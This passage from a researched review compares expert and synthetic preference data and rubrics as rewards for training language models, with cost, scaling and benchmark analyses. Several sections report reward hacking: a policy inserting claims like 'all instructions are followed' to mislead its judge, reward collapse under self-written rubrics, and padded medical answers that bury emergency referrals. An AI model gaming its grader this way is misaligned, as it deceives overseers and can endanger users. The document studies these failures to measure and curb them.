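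The team priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and both answers, and a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, chose between the answers 32 times, with the majority choice taken as the verdict. This came to 1.0 cent per helpfulness pair and 1.9 cents per summary pair, so $100 buys 76 human helpfulness pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. The team tested five budgets from $100 to $1,000 for both sources, plus $13,000 for human data alone, which buys 10,000 pairs.

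Synthetic data gave the models most of their improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. Olmo got worse with more data. Its helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

By contrast, models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human helpfulness sets, stayed close to their starting level at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data did not match synthetic data at any budget. A small amount of human data even lowered Qwen's win rate, from 41% before training to 20% after 230 pairs, though 10,000 pairs raised it to 52%. Varying the assumed price of a human pair between $1.00 and $1.60 did not change the overall pattern.

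The helpfulness results for Llama and Qwen fit the bias formula: cheap data does better at first, then stops bringing improvement. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this ceiling comes from relying on one small generator and one judge, but they did not test this by replacing either. The results also don't show the budget at which human data overtakes cheap data, because there was no human helpfulness set between $1,000 and $13,000.

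According to their cost records, about 99% of the synthetic budget paid for the judge's 32 votes on each pair, yet on helpfulness a single vote matched the majority 92% of the time. Using one vote would have cut the price per pair from 1 cent to about a twentieth of a cent. If the 8% of votes that deviated were random mistakes, 1.4 times as many pairs would have made up for them. Repeated voting was therefore an expensive way to remove random error, and it had no effect on preferences that the judge expressed consistently.

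Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either, as no mixture beat the better single source on average. Llama's summaries, for example, won 52% to 56% of comparisons after mixed training, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. For each mixture, the team split $13,000 by fixed shares, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even the 5% share bought about 64,000 of them for helpfulness, against 9,500 human pairs. None of the mixtures used human labels selectively, for instance on the pairs that were hardest for the judge.

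Human preference data was not always good. One of the sets, Stanford Human Preferences, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models perform worse than they had at the start. Restricting it to serious question-and-answer forums and to clear differences in score did not fix the problem.

The study has limited relevance to expert rubrics. Its human labels are ordinary preferences, and a short clinical rubric costs as much as about 23 of them. DPO uses no separate reward model, so the study did not test how either kind of data would affect one. All the models were fairly small, and a stronger generator or judge might raise the best performance achievable with synthetic data.

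Scoring with a language model is a more serious concern, because the scorer may favour the same kinds of response as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, gpt-oss-20b agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the researchers agreed only 60% of the time. The instructions for judging summaries also put brevity ahead of coverage. Models trained on human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic ones, so length may explain some of the gap on this task.

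### Diminishing returns

Other researchers have measured how reward models improve with more data, but have not compared prices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula in which accuracy on helpfulness data grows by 0.015 times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point, and forty times as much data adds 5.5. It found no such simple pattern on a set of summaries.

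The largest experiment is *WorldPM*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025). The team, from Alibaba and Fudan University, collected 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found three different patterns:

- On pairs whose worse answer contains a planted error or goes off topic, test loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size.
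- On pairs with a checkable right answer, such as mathematics and code, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did.
- On pairs that reflect people's or models' subjective preferences, more data brought no consistent improvement.

The team attributes the third pattern partly to style. As the data grew, length and formatting influenced their models less, but some of the subjective tests reward those features. More data may therefore have made the models better judges in a way that lowers their scores on these tests.

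Quality mattered even at this scale. A model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for the same number of pairs from Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, although most of the test is not about mathematics.

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy, and there the returns are smaller still. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the link in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimized against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the score being optimized kept improving. This is overoptimization, a form of reward hacking. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score by

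R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and is back to zero when d is 12. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

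Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The reasoning is that M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. If answer quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is no more than about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.3 standard deviations for 100 comparisons and 4.5 for 10,000. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point only as the amount of data grows. If the policy moves further than the data support, K rises without any gain, and overoptimization becomes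 likely.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used the reward models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm did almost as well (99.0%), so the exact form is uncertain, but both forms imply steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed a third of the labels. They did not test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

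This reduces the value of the 40-to-1 advantage in the earlier illustration. Suppose the budget buys either 1,000 expert labels or enough synthetic labels to provide as much information as 40,000 expert labels. If the gain is proportional to √log M, the synthetic labels make it only 24% larger. A shared bias in those labels could easily outweigh that increase.

### Errors among the best answers

Preference accuracy, the measure used in RubricBench, counts a mistake about two poor answers the same as a mistake about two excellent ones, but mistakes about excellent answers matter more in training. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using a standard result about policies trained with a penalty for moving away from their starting point. The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength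 of the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets 148 times the boost of one with a reward of 0.5. The trained policy therefore writes mostly answers that the reward model scores near the top, so the order of the rest hardly matters.

An example calculated from their formula compares two hypothetical reward models. One reverses the order of the worse half of answers and the other reverses the order of the better half, but both rank all other pairs correctly. Each gets 75% of random pairs right, since it fails only when both answers come from the reversed half. With λ at 0.1, a policy trained on perfect rewards would beat 90.0% of the original policy's answers. Reversing the worse half lowers this to 89.8%, while reversing the better half lowers it to 59.5%.

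The team then tried to correct this kind of error in rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then refined it by comparing two answers and adding criteria that told them apart. The answers came either from a model the team calls good (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or from a stronger one it calls great (Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the most elaborate version, GPT-4.1 compared four pairs of great answers from several strong models. The team used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the results for 5,000 medical prompts.

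| Rubrics | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The number of prompts stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from better rubrics. In finance, with only 1,147 prompts, the win rate rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. A separate check measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences. Between the first draft and the most elaborate version, agreement rose from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong answers and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weaker ones. The figures for strong answers are below 50% because ties counted as errors. Even the most elaborate rubrics were less reliable on strong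 answers, which matter most in training.

Several of the researchers work at Scale AI, but a model wrote every rubric, so the results do not directly promote the company's annotation business. The larger weakness is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so part of the rise may reflect its biases. The more independent HealthBench scores rose less.

These results matter for premise 4 because rubrics and preference pairs seem to need very different amounts of data. *Chasing the Tail* reports that adding 5,000 answers from stronger models did not make an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model better at guiding the policy. Other teams have succeeded with such answers, but they used up to 20 million examples. A rubric lists the features of an answer that matter, which a scalar reward model has to infer from its examples. There is therefore good evidence that fitting reward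 models to preference pairs requires very large datasets, but much less evidence that using rubrics directly as rewards does.

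## What happens when expert rubrics are used as rewards

The best evidence for premise 4, that training needs large numbers of examples, comes from reward models fitted to preference pairs. When rubrics are used directly as the reward, about a thousand prompts have been enough to produce clear improvements. Two of the studies that found this used expert rubrics from Surge AI, but neither trained a second policy on synthetic rubrics for comparison. Researchers who compared the two kinds of rubric on the same medical prompts found that physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote after reading an expert's answer.

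### How far 900 rubrics go

A preference label covers only two answers, whereas a rubric can score every new answer the policy writes. Surge AI's training prompts have a median of 19 criteria. With about 900 prompts and, say, 16 answers to each, one pass through the set produces 14,400 scored answers and

900 × 16 × 19 ≈ 274,000 verdicts.

These would cost about $37 at the price of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on ProfBench. Having clinicians write 900 short rubrics would cost about $26,500 at the clinical study's rate, so reusing the rubrics is far cheaper than writing more.

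Having many criteria also helps because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers in the same group. If a policy meets each of 19 independent criteria 58% of the time, it meets all 19 in about one answer in 30,000 (0.58¹⁹ ≈ 0.00003). If only perfect answers earned a reward, every answer in almost every group would score zero, and the policy would learn almost nothing. With a reward for the share of criteria met, an answer that meets 12 scores higher than one that meets 10. Real criteria are not independent, but Mehta and colleagues report that even the best model on their public benchmark met every criterion in only 40.4% of tasks.

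Reusing the same expert prompts and rubrics eventually stops helping. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for judging with rubrics, includes a small training run on about 320 expert-written prompts and rubrics from AdvancedIF. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 12,800 answers over five passes, and judging them cost about $12. The average reward rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Judging more answers to the same prompts also cannot teach a model about kinds of request that are missing from the set.

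### Physicians' rubrics and synthetic rubrics on the same prompts

HealthBench has physician-written rubrics for every prompt, which allows a direct comparison. Gunjal and colleagues held out 1,000 of its prompts for testing and used about 3,500 others to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They varied what the model learned from and scored each trained version against the physicians' criteria. In the three rubric conditions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall grade.

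| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's grade, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judge's grade, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Synthetic rubrics written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did not come first, even though they had the advantage that the held-out prompts were scored with criteria of the same kind. But the 1.1-point difference at the top is too small to show that the synthetic rubrics were better. The table has no error bars, and another run in the same paper, also with reference-based rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 37.2%. If two runs this similar can differ by 1.3 points, the top two rows are best read as a tie.

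Access to a reference answer made a larger difference, of 3.9 points. In a separate comparison of rubric writers, o3-mini's rubrics gave a similar result, 32.4% without references. But GPT-4o's rubrics reached 34.2% without references, only 0.6 points below the physicians' rubrics. That comparison used about 4,000 training prompts instead of 3,500, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but a better rubric writer seems to make up for much of the missing expert help.

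One of the paper's medical examples shows how a reference answer can affect a rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric makes this recommendation an essential criterion. Without the reference answer, a model might have relied on the formula alone and written a rubric that rewarded the larger dose. A mistake in the reference answer could also carry over into the rubric.

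People can therefore contribute to the policy's training by writing answers as well as rubrics. How the developer uses the answers matters a great deal. Imitating expert answers gave the lowest score in the table, while turning reference answers into criteria gave the highest, possibly because a policy that imitates an answer also copies its omissions, whereas a rubric can include the important facts and still let the policy add others.

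Developers may therefore be able to use existing expert answers, such as worked solutions in textbooks, instead of newly written rubrics. If the answers don't exist yet, the saving depends on whether an expert can write an answer faster than a rubric, which the study did not measure. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells many kinds of expert labour. The tie doesn't promote expert rubrics, but the emphasis on expert guidance still suits the company.

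The design may also have hidden some of the value of the physicians' work. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and it gave an overall grade, which lets a judge overlook individual criteria. A stronger judge that checked each criterion separately might have shown a clearer difference between the two sources.

### Nine hundred tasks from Surge AI

The strongest results for small expert sets come from Surge AI, which sells such data. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the ComplexConstraints training prompts, using the share of criteria met as the reward and GPT-5 mini as the judge. On the remaining tenth of the prompts, which they kept for testing, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a Qwen3 model about sixty times larger. The larger model had no training on tasks of this type, so the result doesn't show that the small model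 matches it in general.

The improvement carried over to two outside benchmarks. On AdvancedIF, the share of tasks in which the model met every criterion rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. On MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, the score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. The largest gain there was in following an instruction given earlier in the conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was a single turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over several. If so, the training set did not need to cover many kinds of request, because the model was learning a general skill. Nine hundred rubrics might help less in a field where each prompt depends on different facts.

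Careful work on individual criteria may also have helped. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so the expert rewrote the criterion to specify that it meant the poetic device. Without this change, the reward would have penalised ordinary phrases in every answer to that prompt, and the policy would have learned to avoid them.

The study can't show how much of the gain came from expert authorship. Mehta and colleagues report a single training run and did not train another policy on the same prompts with synthetic rubrics. Experts also wrote the prompts and adjusted their difficulty against a leading model, so well-chosen prompts with cheaper rubrics might have worked just as well. They cite RubricBench's 27-point gap in support of expert rubrics, but that gap comes from judging, not training.

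AdvancedIF, one of the two outside tests, is also less independent than Mehta and colleagues suggest when they describe it as independently designed, with different rubric authors. Meta designed it, but according to a footnote in *AdvancedIF*, the vendor Surge supplied the annotators. Even if different people wrote the two sets of rubrics, they may have followed similar conventions, so the gain on MultiChallenge is better evidence that the skill transfers.

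### Rubrics for agents

Surge AI has also used expert rubrics to train an agent, a model that carries out a task by calling software tools over many steps. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The shop has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, products and support tickets, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. One task is to find all the November orders for a product, but the search tool returns at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list.

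Experts designed the tasks and wrote the rubrics. A judge checks the agent's final response, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets. To meet a typical criterion, the response must point out that a power supply is too weak for the chosen graphics card. The team trained GLM 4.6, a large open model, on 1,000 tasks, going through the set once. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the shop.

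| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out CoreCraft tasks, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in many programs) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

After training, the agent solved about 17 more of the 150 held-out tasks. The Toolathlon result is more surprising, because its tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. Over three runs of that test, the share of tasks the agent solved every time rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, so it became more reliable as well as more capable.

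A thousand expert tasks can evidently improve a large model that is already strong. But the policy was learning from the rubrics in a realistic environment, and practice there could account for part of the gain. The team leaves a comparison with synthetic tasks or simplified rubrics to future work. Many of the criteria test facts recorded in the shop's database, so a model with access to the records might be able to write acceptable criteria. Testing this would be useful, since CoreCraft is another Surge AI product.

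### AdvancedIF and its machine-written training rubrics

For RIFL, the training method in the AdvancedIF paper, people at Surge wrote the training prompts, but a version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model, wrote the training rubrics after learning from thousands of expert examples. AdvancedIF is often described as a set of expert rubrics, but that is true only of its benchmark.

Experts also provided the judge's training data by marking whether each answer met each criterion and giving a reason. The Meta team first trained a copy of Maverick to imitate these judgements on about 5,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts' verdicts. They measured agreement on held-out examples by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when judge and human agree completely.

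| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick before this training | 0.515 |
| After imitating expert judgements | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, without this training | 0.723 |

The human verdicts made Maverick a much better judge, but only about as good as a reasoning model the team could have used without further training. With a score of 0.728, the judge also still makes many errors that a policy can exploit. In early runs, the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. The team responded by adding two criteria to every rubric, requiring that answers contain no odd material such as self-praise and that they not break off partway.

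With these changes, RIFL raised Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1% and its MultiChallenge score from 37.4% to 40.3%. Maverick already scored 89.9% on IFEval and gained only 0.1 points there. The results depended heavily on how the team turned verdicts into a reward.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | Standing instructions from the developer | Average |
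|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| 1 if the answer meets every criterion, otherwise 0 | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Average of the two rewards above | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

(The paper prints an average of 55.7% in the last row, but the three scores beside it average 52.8%.)

Rewarding the share of criteria met worked well for Surge AI's small model, but here it made Maverick worse at complex instructions. The benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which favours a reward that does the same. Maverick also met all the criteria on about half of the benchmark before training. If its training prompts were similar, most groups would have contained both perfect and imperfect answers, so Maverick could still learn from the stricter reward. For Qwen3-4B on ComplexConstraints,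 perfect answers were probably too rare for this. The choice of reward changed the average by up to 5.3 points, nearly as much as training itself did, so a comparison of expert and synthetic rubrics would need to use the same reward for both.

Mehta and colleagues note that their 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF exceeds RIFL's 6.7, though they call the comparison suggestive rather than controlled. Before training, Surge's model failed 71.8% of the tasks and RIFL's failed 48.6%, so Surge's method removed 12% of failures and RIFL 14%. On MultiChallenge, Surge's method gained more points and also removed a larger share of failures (17% against 5%). Because the models and training methods differ so much, these results are little evidence about who should write the rubrics.

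### A thousand tasks with rubrics from models

A thousand synthetic rubrics may be enough if a thousand expert ones are. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 tasks, most of them questions about science and medicine. For each task, a model spends up to ten steps searching for relevant facts, points of dispute and common mistakes, then turns its notes into a list of equally weighted yes-or-no criteria. The search is meant to supply specialist knowledge that a model tends to leave out when asked directly for a rubric.

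Mei and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate 1,000 examples of a larger model using search tools. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using four answers per task and five passes, or about 20,000 scored answers. The conditions differed only in the source of the rubrics. In one, the policy wrote the rubrics itself, and after each round of training the updated policy wrote a new set for the same tasks. The averages below combine three tests of research with search tools and three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

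| Source of the rubrics | Research tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Rubrics supplied with the source datasets | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy itself, first round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy itself, third round | 49.4 | 73.0 |

Rubrics from GPT-5 and Gemini did at least as well on average as those supplied with the datasets. Most of the supplied rubrics were not written by experts, although the paper describes them as expert-authored. Only 200 of the 1,000 tasks come from HealthBench. Another 400 come from the medicine and science sets of Gunjal and colleagues, for which OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, and 300 come from ResearchQA, whose criteria were extracted from survey articles. The table therefore compares several kinds of largely synthetic rubric. Most of the tests used 400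 questions or fewer, so a difference of a point or two between sources may be due to chance.

The study is better evidence about how many training examples are needed. Its policies mostly outscored similar-sized search models trained on 25,000 to 90,000 examples. This shows that a small training set can produce a competitive policy without an expert writing a rubric for each task. It doesn't show that extra examples are useless, because the search models also had different starting points and rewards.

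Repeated training on self-written rubrics can eventually make a model worse, and more prompts would not fix this. When Mei and colleagues continued the process with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average score on the research tests fell from 51.3 after the second round to 22.7 after the fourth. The share of answers with extreme rewards (0 or at least 0.99) had already risen from 5.4% in the second round to 19.5% in the third, while the test scores were still holding up. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking that builds up over the rounds, because each distorted policy writes the rubrics for the next one. They recommend stopping once the share of extreme rewards exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round.

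### Varying the source and the number

Several experiments from 2026 vary the source of the rubrics while holding the number of prompts fixed. *APTER* (2026) comes closest to testing the value of expertise. It compares rubrics that draw on a shared framework of criteria, defined by experts for the field, with rubrics built independently for each question. With the same questions, judge and training budget, the HealthBench score was 50.54 with the expert framework and 47.27 without it. On AIME 24, a mathematics competition, the scores were 41.63 and 32.98, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference amounts to fewer than three problems. Here, too, experts influenced the policy without anyone writing a new rubric for every prompt.

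Other experiments compare synthetic rubrics with one another. *RubricArmor* (2026) had several generators write rubrics for the same 2,000 user requests and trained three small policies on each set. Every set improved the policies, and the best generator led on 13 of 15 measures. At a fixed size, the way a model writes its rubrics can determine whether they help. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a study of creative and practical writing, rubrics built in separate discovery and consolidation steps raised a model's score by 0.091 over ordinary fine-tuning, while rubrics from a single request lowered it by 0.006. The two versions had matched training budgets, and the gap remained after reinforcement learning.

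There is less evidence on the effect of the number of prompts. *CDRRM* found that judging scores averaged 85.6 with a rubric generator trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0 with one trained on 12,000. But this tested learning to write rubrics, not using them as rewards. Training on Rubricon's 1,204 prompts and on RubricHub's roughly 30,000 medical ones both raised HealthBench scores considerably, but the policies and judges differed, so comparing the two results doesn't show the effect of adding prompts.

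No published experiment appears to vary both the source of the rubrics and the number of prompts, although HealthBench would allow it without new expert writing. A team could hold out 1,000 prompts and train policies on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 of the others, once with the physicians' rubrics and once with synthetic ones. If the scores with physicians' rubrics levelled off by 1,000 prompts, premise 4 would be false for this kind of training, at least in medicine. If they were still rising at 4,000, the small size of expert sets would be a handicap, and the synthetic results would show how far the cheaper rubrics could make up for it.

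## Whether one set of rubrics can both train and measure

Expert sets suit evaluation, because about a thousand examples can measure a model's accuracy to within three percentage points. The conclusion drawn from the four premises is that they are for evaluation rather than large-scale training, but the same set can also supply training data if developers split it first, as several teams have done with HealthBench. A good score on the held-out part still does not guarantee better answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a policy's score on physicians' question-specific criteria, while its score on their general criteria for an appropriate answer fell by more than half.

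### Why a test can be small

A benchmark estimates one number for each model. If a model gets a share p of n examples right, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

An accuracy of 58% on RubricBench's 1,147 pairs has a margin of error of ±2.9 points, far smaller than the rubric gap. The public part of ComplexConstraints has only 75 prompts, so a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of ±11 points.

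The formula does not include model size, so 1,147 pairs measure a large model as precisely as a small one. Training is harder, because the training set must cover every kind of request that the policy cannot already handle.

Small subsets and small differences between methods are still hard to interpret. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error for RubricBench's roughly 80 safety pairs is about ±11 points. When two methods judge the same pairs, only the pairs they judge differently affect the gap between their scores. SVR and the judge with human rubrics differed on 307 pairs, so the 0.3-point gap between them has a margin of 1.96 × √307 / 1,147, or ±3.0 points, and these data don't show which is better. The margin covers only chance, not wrong labels or an unusual selection of examples.

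### RubricBench as training data

A scalar reward model trained on RubricBench would have about 1/35,000 as many pairs as the 40 million collected for Skywork-Reward-V2. The training would also compromise tests on HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, because RubricBench takes its pairs from those sets and the model would already have seen some of their examples.

Training on the pairs might also mislead a reward model, because the filter favours pairs whose worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the preferred answer in 26.5% of the general chat pairs. Reversing all its verdicts would give about 73.5%, above the 61.3% that the best automated rubric method achieved on those pairs. A reward model could learn a similar shortcut, such as preferring the shorter and plainer answer, and a policy trained against it would then write curt replies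 even when the user needs detail. This is an inference from the benchmark's design, as Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the pairs.

The rubrics don't have this problem, because the annotators wrote them without seeing the answers. A developer could discard the answers and train directly on the instructions, with the rubrics as rewards. RubricBench has slightly more of them than Surge AI's training set, which was large enough to improve a small model. The concession about size is therefore weakest for this kind of training, where rubrics matter most. However, RubricBench would no longer be a fair test of the trained model.

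### HealthBench as training set and test

Contamination occurs when test examples, or close copies of them, end up in the training data. The model may then score well by remembering them. The usual remedy is to set some examples aside before training, as Gunjal et al. and *Rubricon* did with HealthBench.

Other teams use HealthBench only as a final test. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's model-written medical rubrics. The model's HealthBench score rose from 37.4 to 52.0 with the standard rubric reward, and to 52.3 with the paper's own method, which shows the model some of the criteria it keeps missing.

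Scores from the two designs do not belong in one ranking, because a gain means something different in each. When the training and test prompts both come from HealthBench, a gain shows that the policy can satisfy the same kind of rubric on new questions. However, HealthBench's shared criteria appear in both sets, so a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics has been trained on some of the criteria used to test it. When the training data come from elsewhere, a gain also shows that the skill carries over to rubrics written by other people.

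Datasets with different names can still share prompts, since large collections reuse existing ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained on RubricHub's science prompts and tested on ResearchQA. Some of the test questions were also in the training data, so they reported results only for the 368 that were not.

Surge AI avoided the problem by keeping its public test prompts separate from its training prompts. But a small expert-written set is hard to split. HealthBench is large enough to spare 1,000 of its 5,000 prompts, but halving ProfBench's 80 tasks would leave 40 for testing, where a 50% pass rate would have a margin of error of about ±15 points.

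### Higher scores, worse answers

Splitting stops a policy from remembering test answers, but it can still learn habits that earn points under most rubrics without helping the user. To measure this, the team behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They then scored it on two parts of HealthBench, neither of which was in the training data:

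- *Coverage* is the score on the criteria that belong to each individual question.
- *Appropriateness* is the score on the shared criteria that a panel of physicians agreed on. These check, for example, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. When the 4B training was repeated, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps.

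After training, the policy's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores, so the team compared its verdicts with physicians' on 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion. Its agreement score was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, though it did worse on complex responses (0.45, against 0.57). The team also had two models compare answers without a rubric, showing each pair in both orders and hiding which policy wrote each answer. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 65.7%, and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, in 93.6%.

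#### Why padding pays

When the reward is a weighted sum of rubric criteria, an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easier ones. The team showed this before training the model by editing its answers to 300 medical questions and measuring the change in reward on a scale from 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the unnecessary test are no larger than noise.

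Their alternative, ProRubric, has a model sort the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If group k has a total weight of W_k, and q_i is 1 when the answer complies with criterion i and 0 when it does not, then

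reward = Σ_k W_k (Π_{i in k} q_i) / Σ_k W_k.

Suppose six equally weighted criteria form two groups of three, one about urgency and one about home care. Under the weighted sum, a long answer that omits only the emergency referral gets 5/6 = 0.83, and a short answer that handles urgency correctly but ignores home care gets 3/6 = 0.50. If a group counts only when all three of its criteria are met, both answers get 0.50. The long answer's other urgency advice no longer adds to its score, but its complete home-care advice still does.

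Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The table compares this reward with other changes to the same training.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the answer limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
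| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counted three times | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Length alone does not explain the fall, since halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely raised appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. One overall grade did as well as ProRubric, so strict grouping is not essential, but it does seem to matter that the policy is not rewarded separately for every criterion.

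ProRubric limited the damage, but the policy trained with it still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness and wrote answers about three times as long. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly chose the ProRubric policy over the untrained model, while GPT-5.6-luna mostly chose the untrained model.

RubricHub's rubrics did harm as rewards but worked well for choosing examples to imitate. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers these rubrics had ranked best, appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the overall HealthBench score was about the same as with ProRubric. However, imitation lowered scores on a medical exam and on graduate-level science questions.

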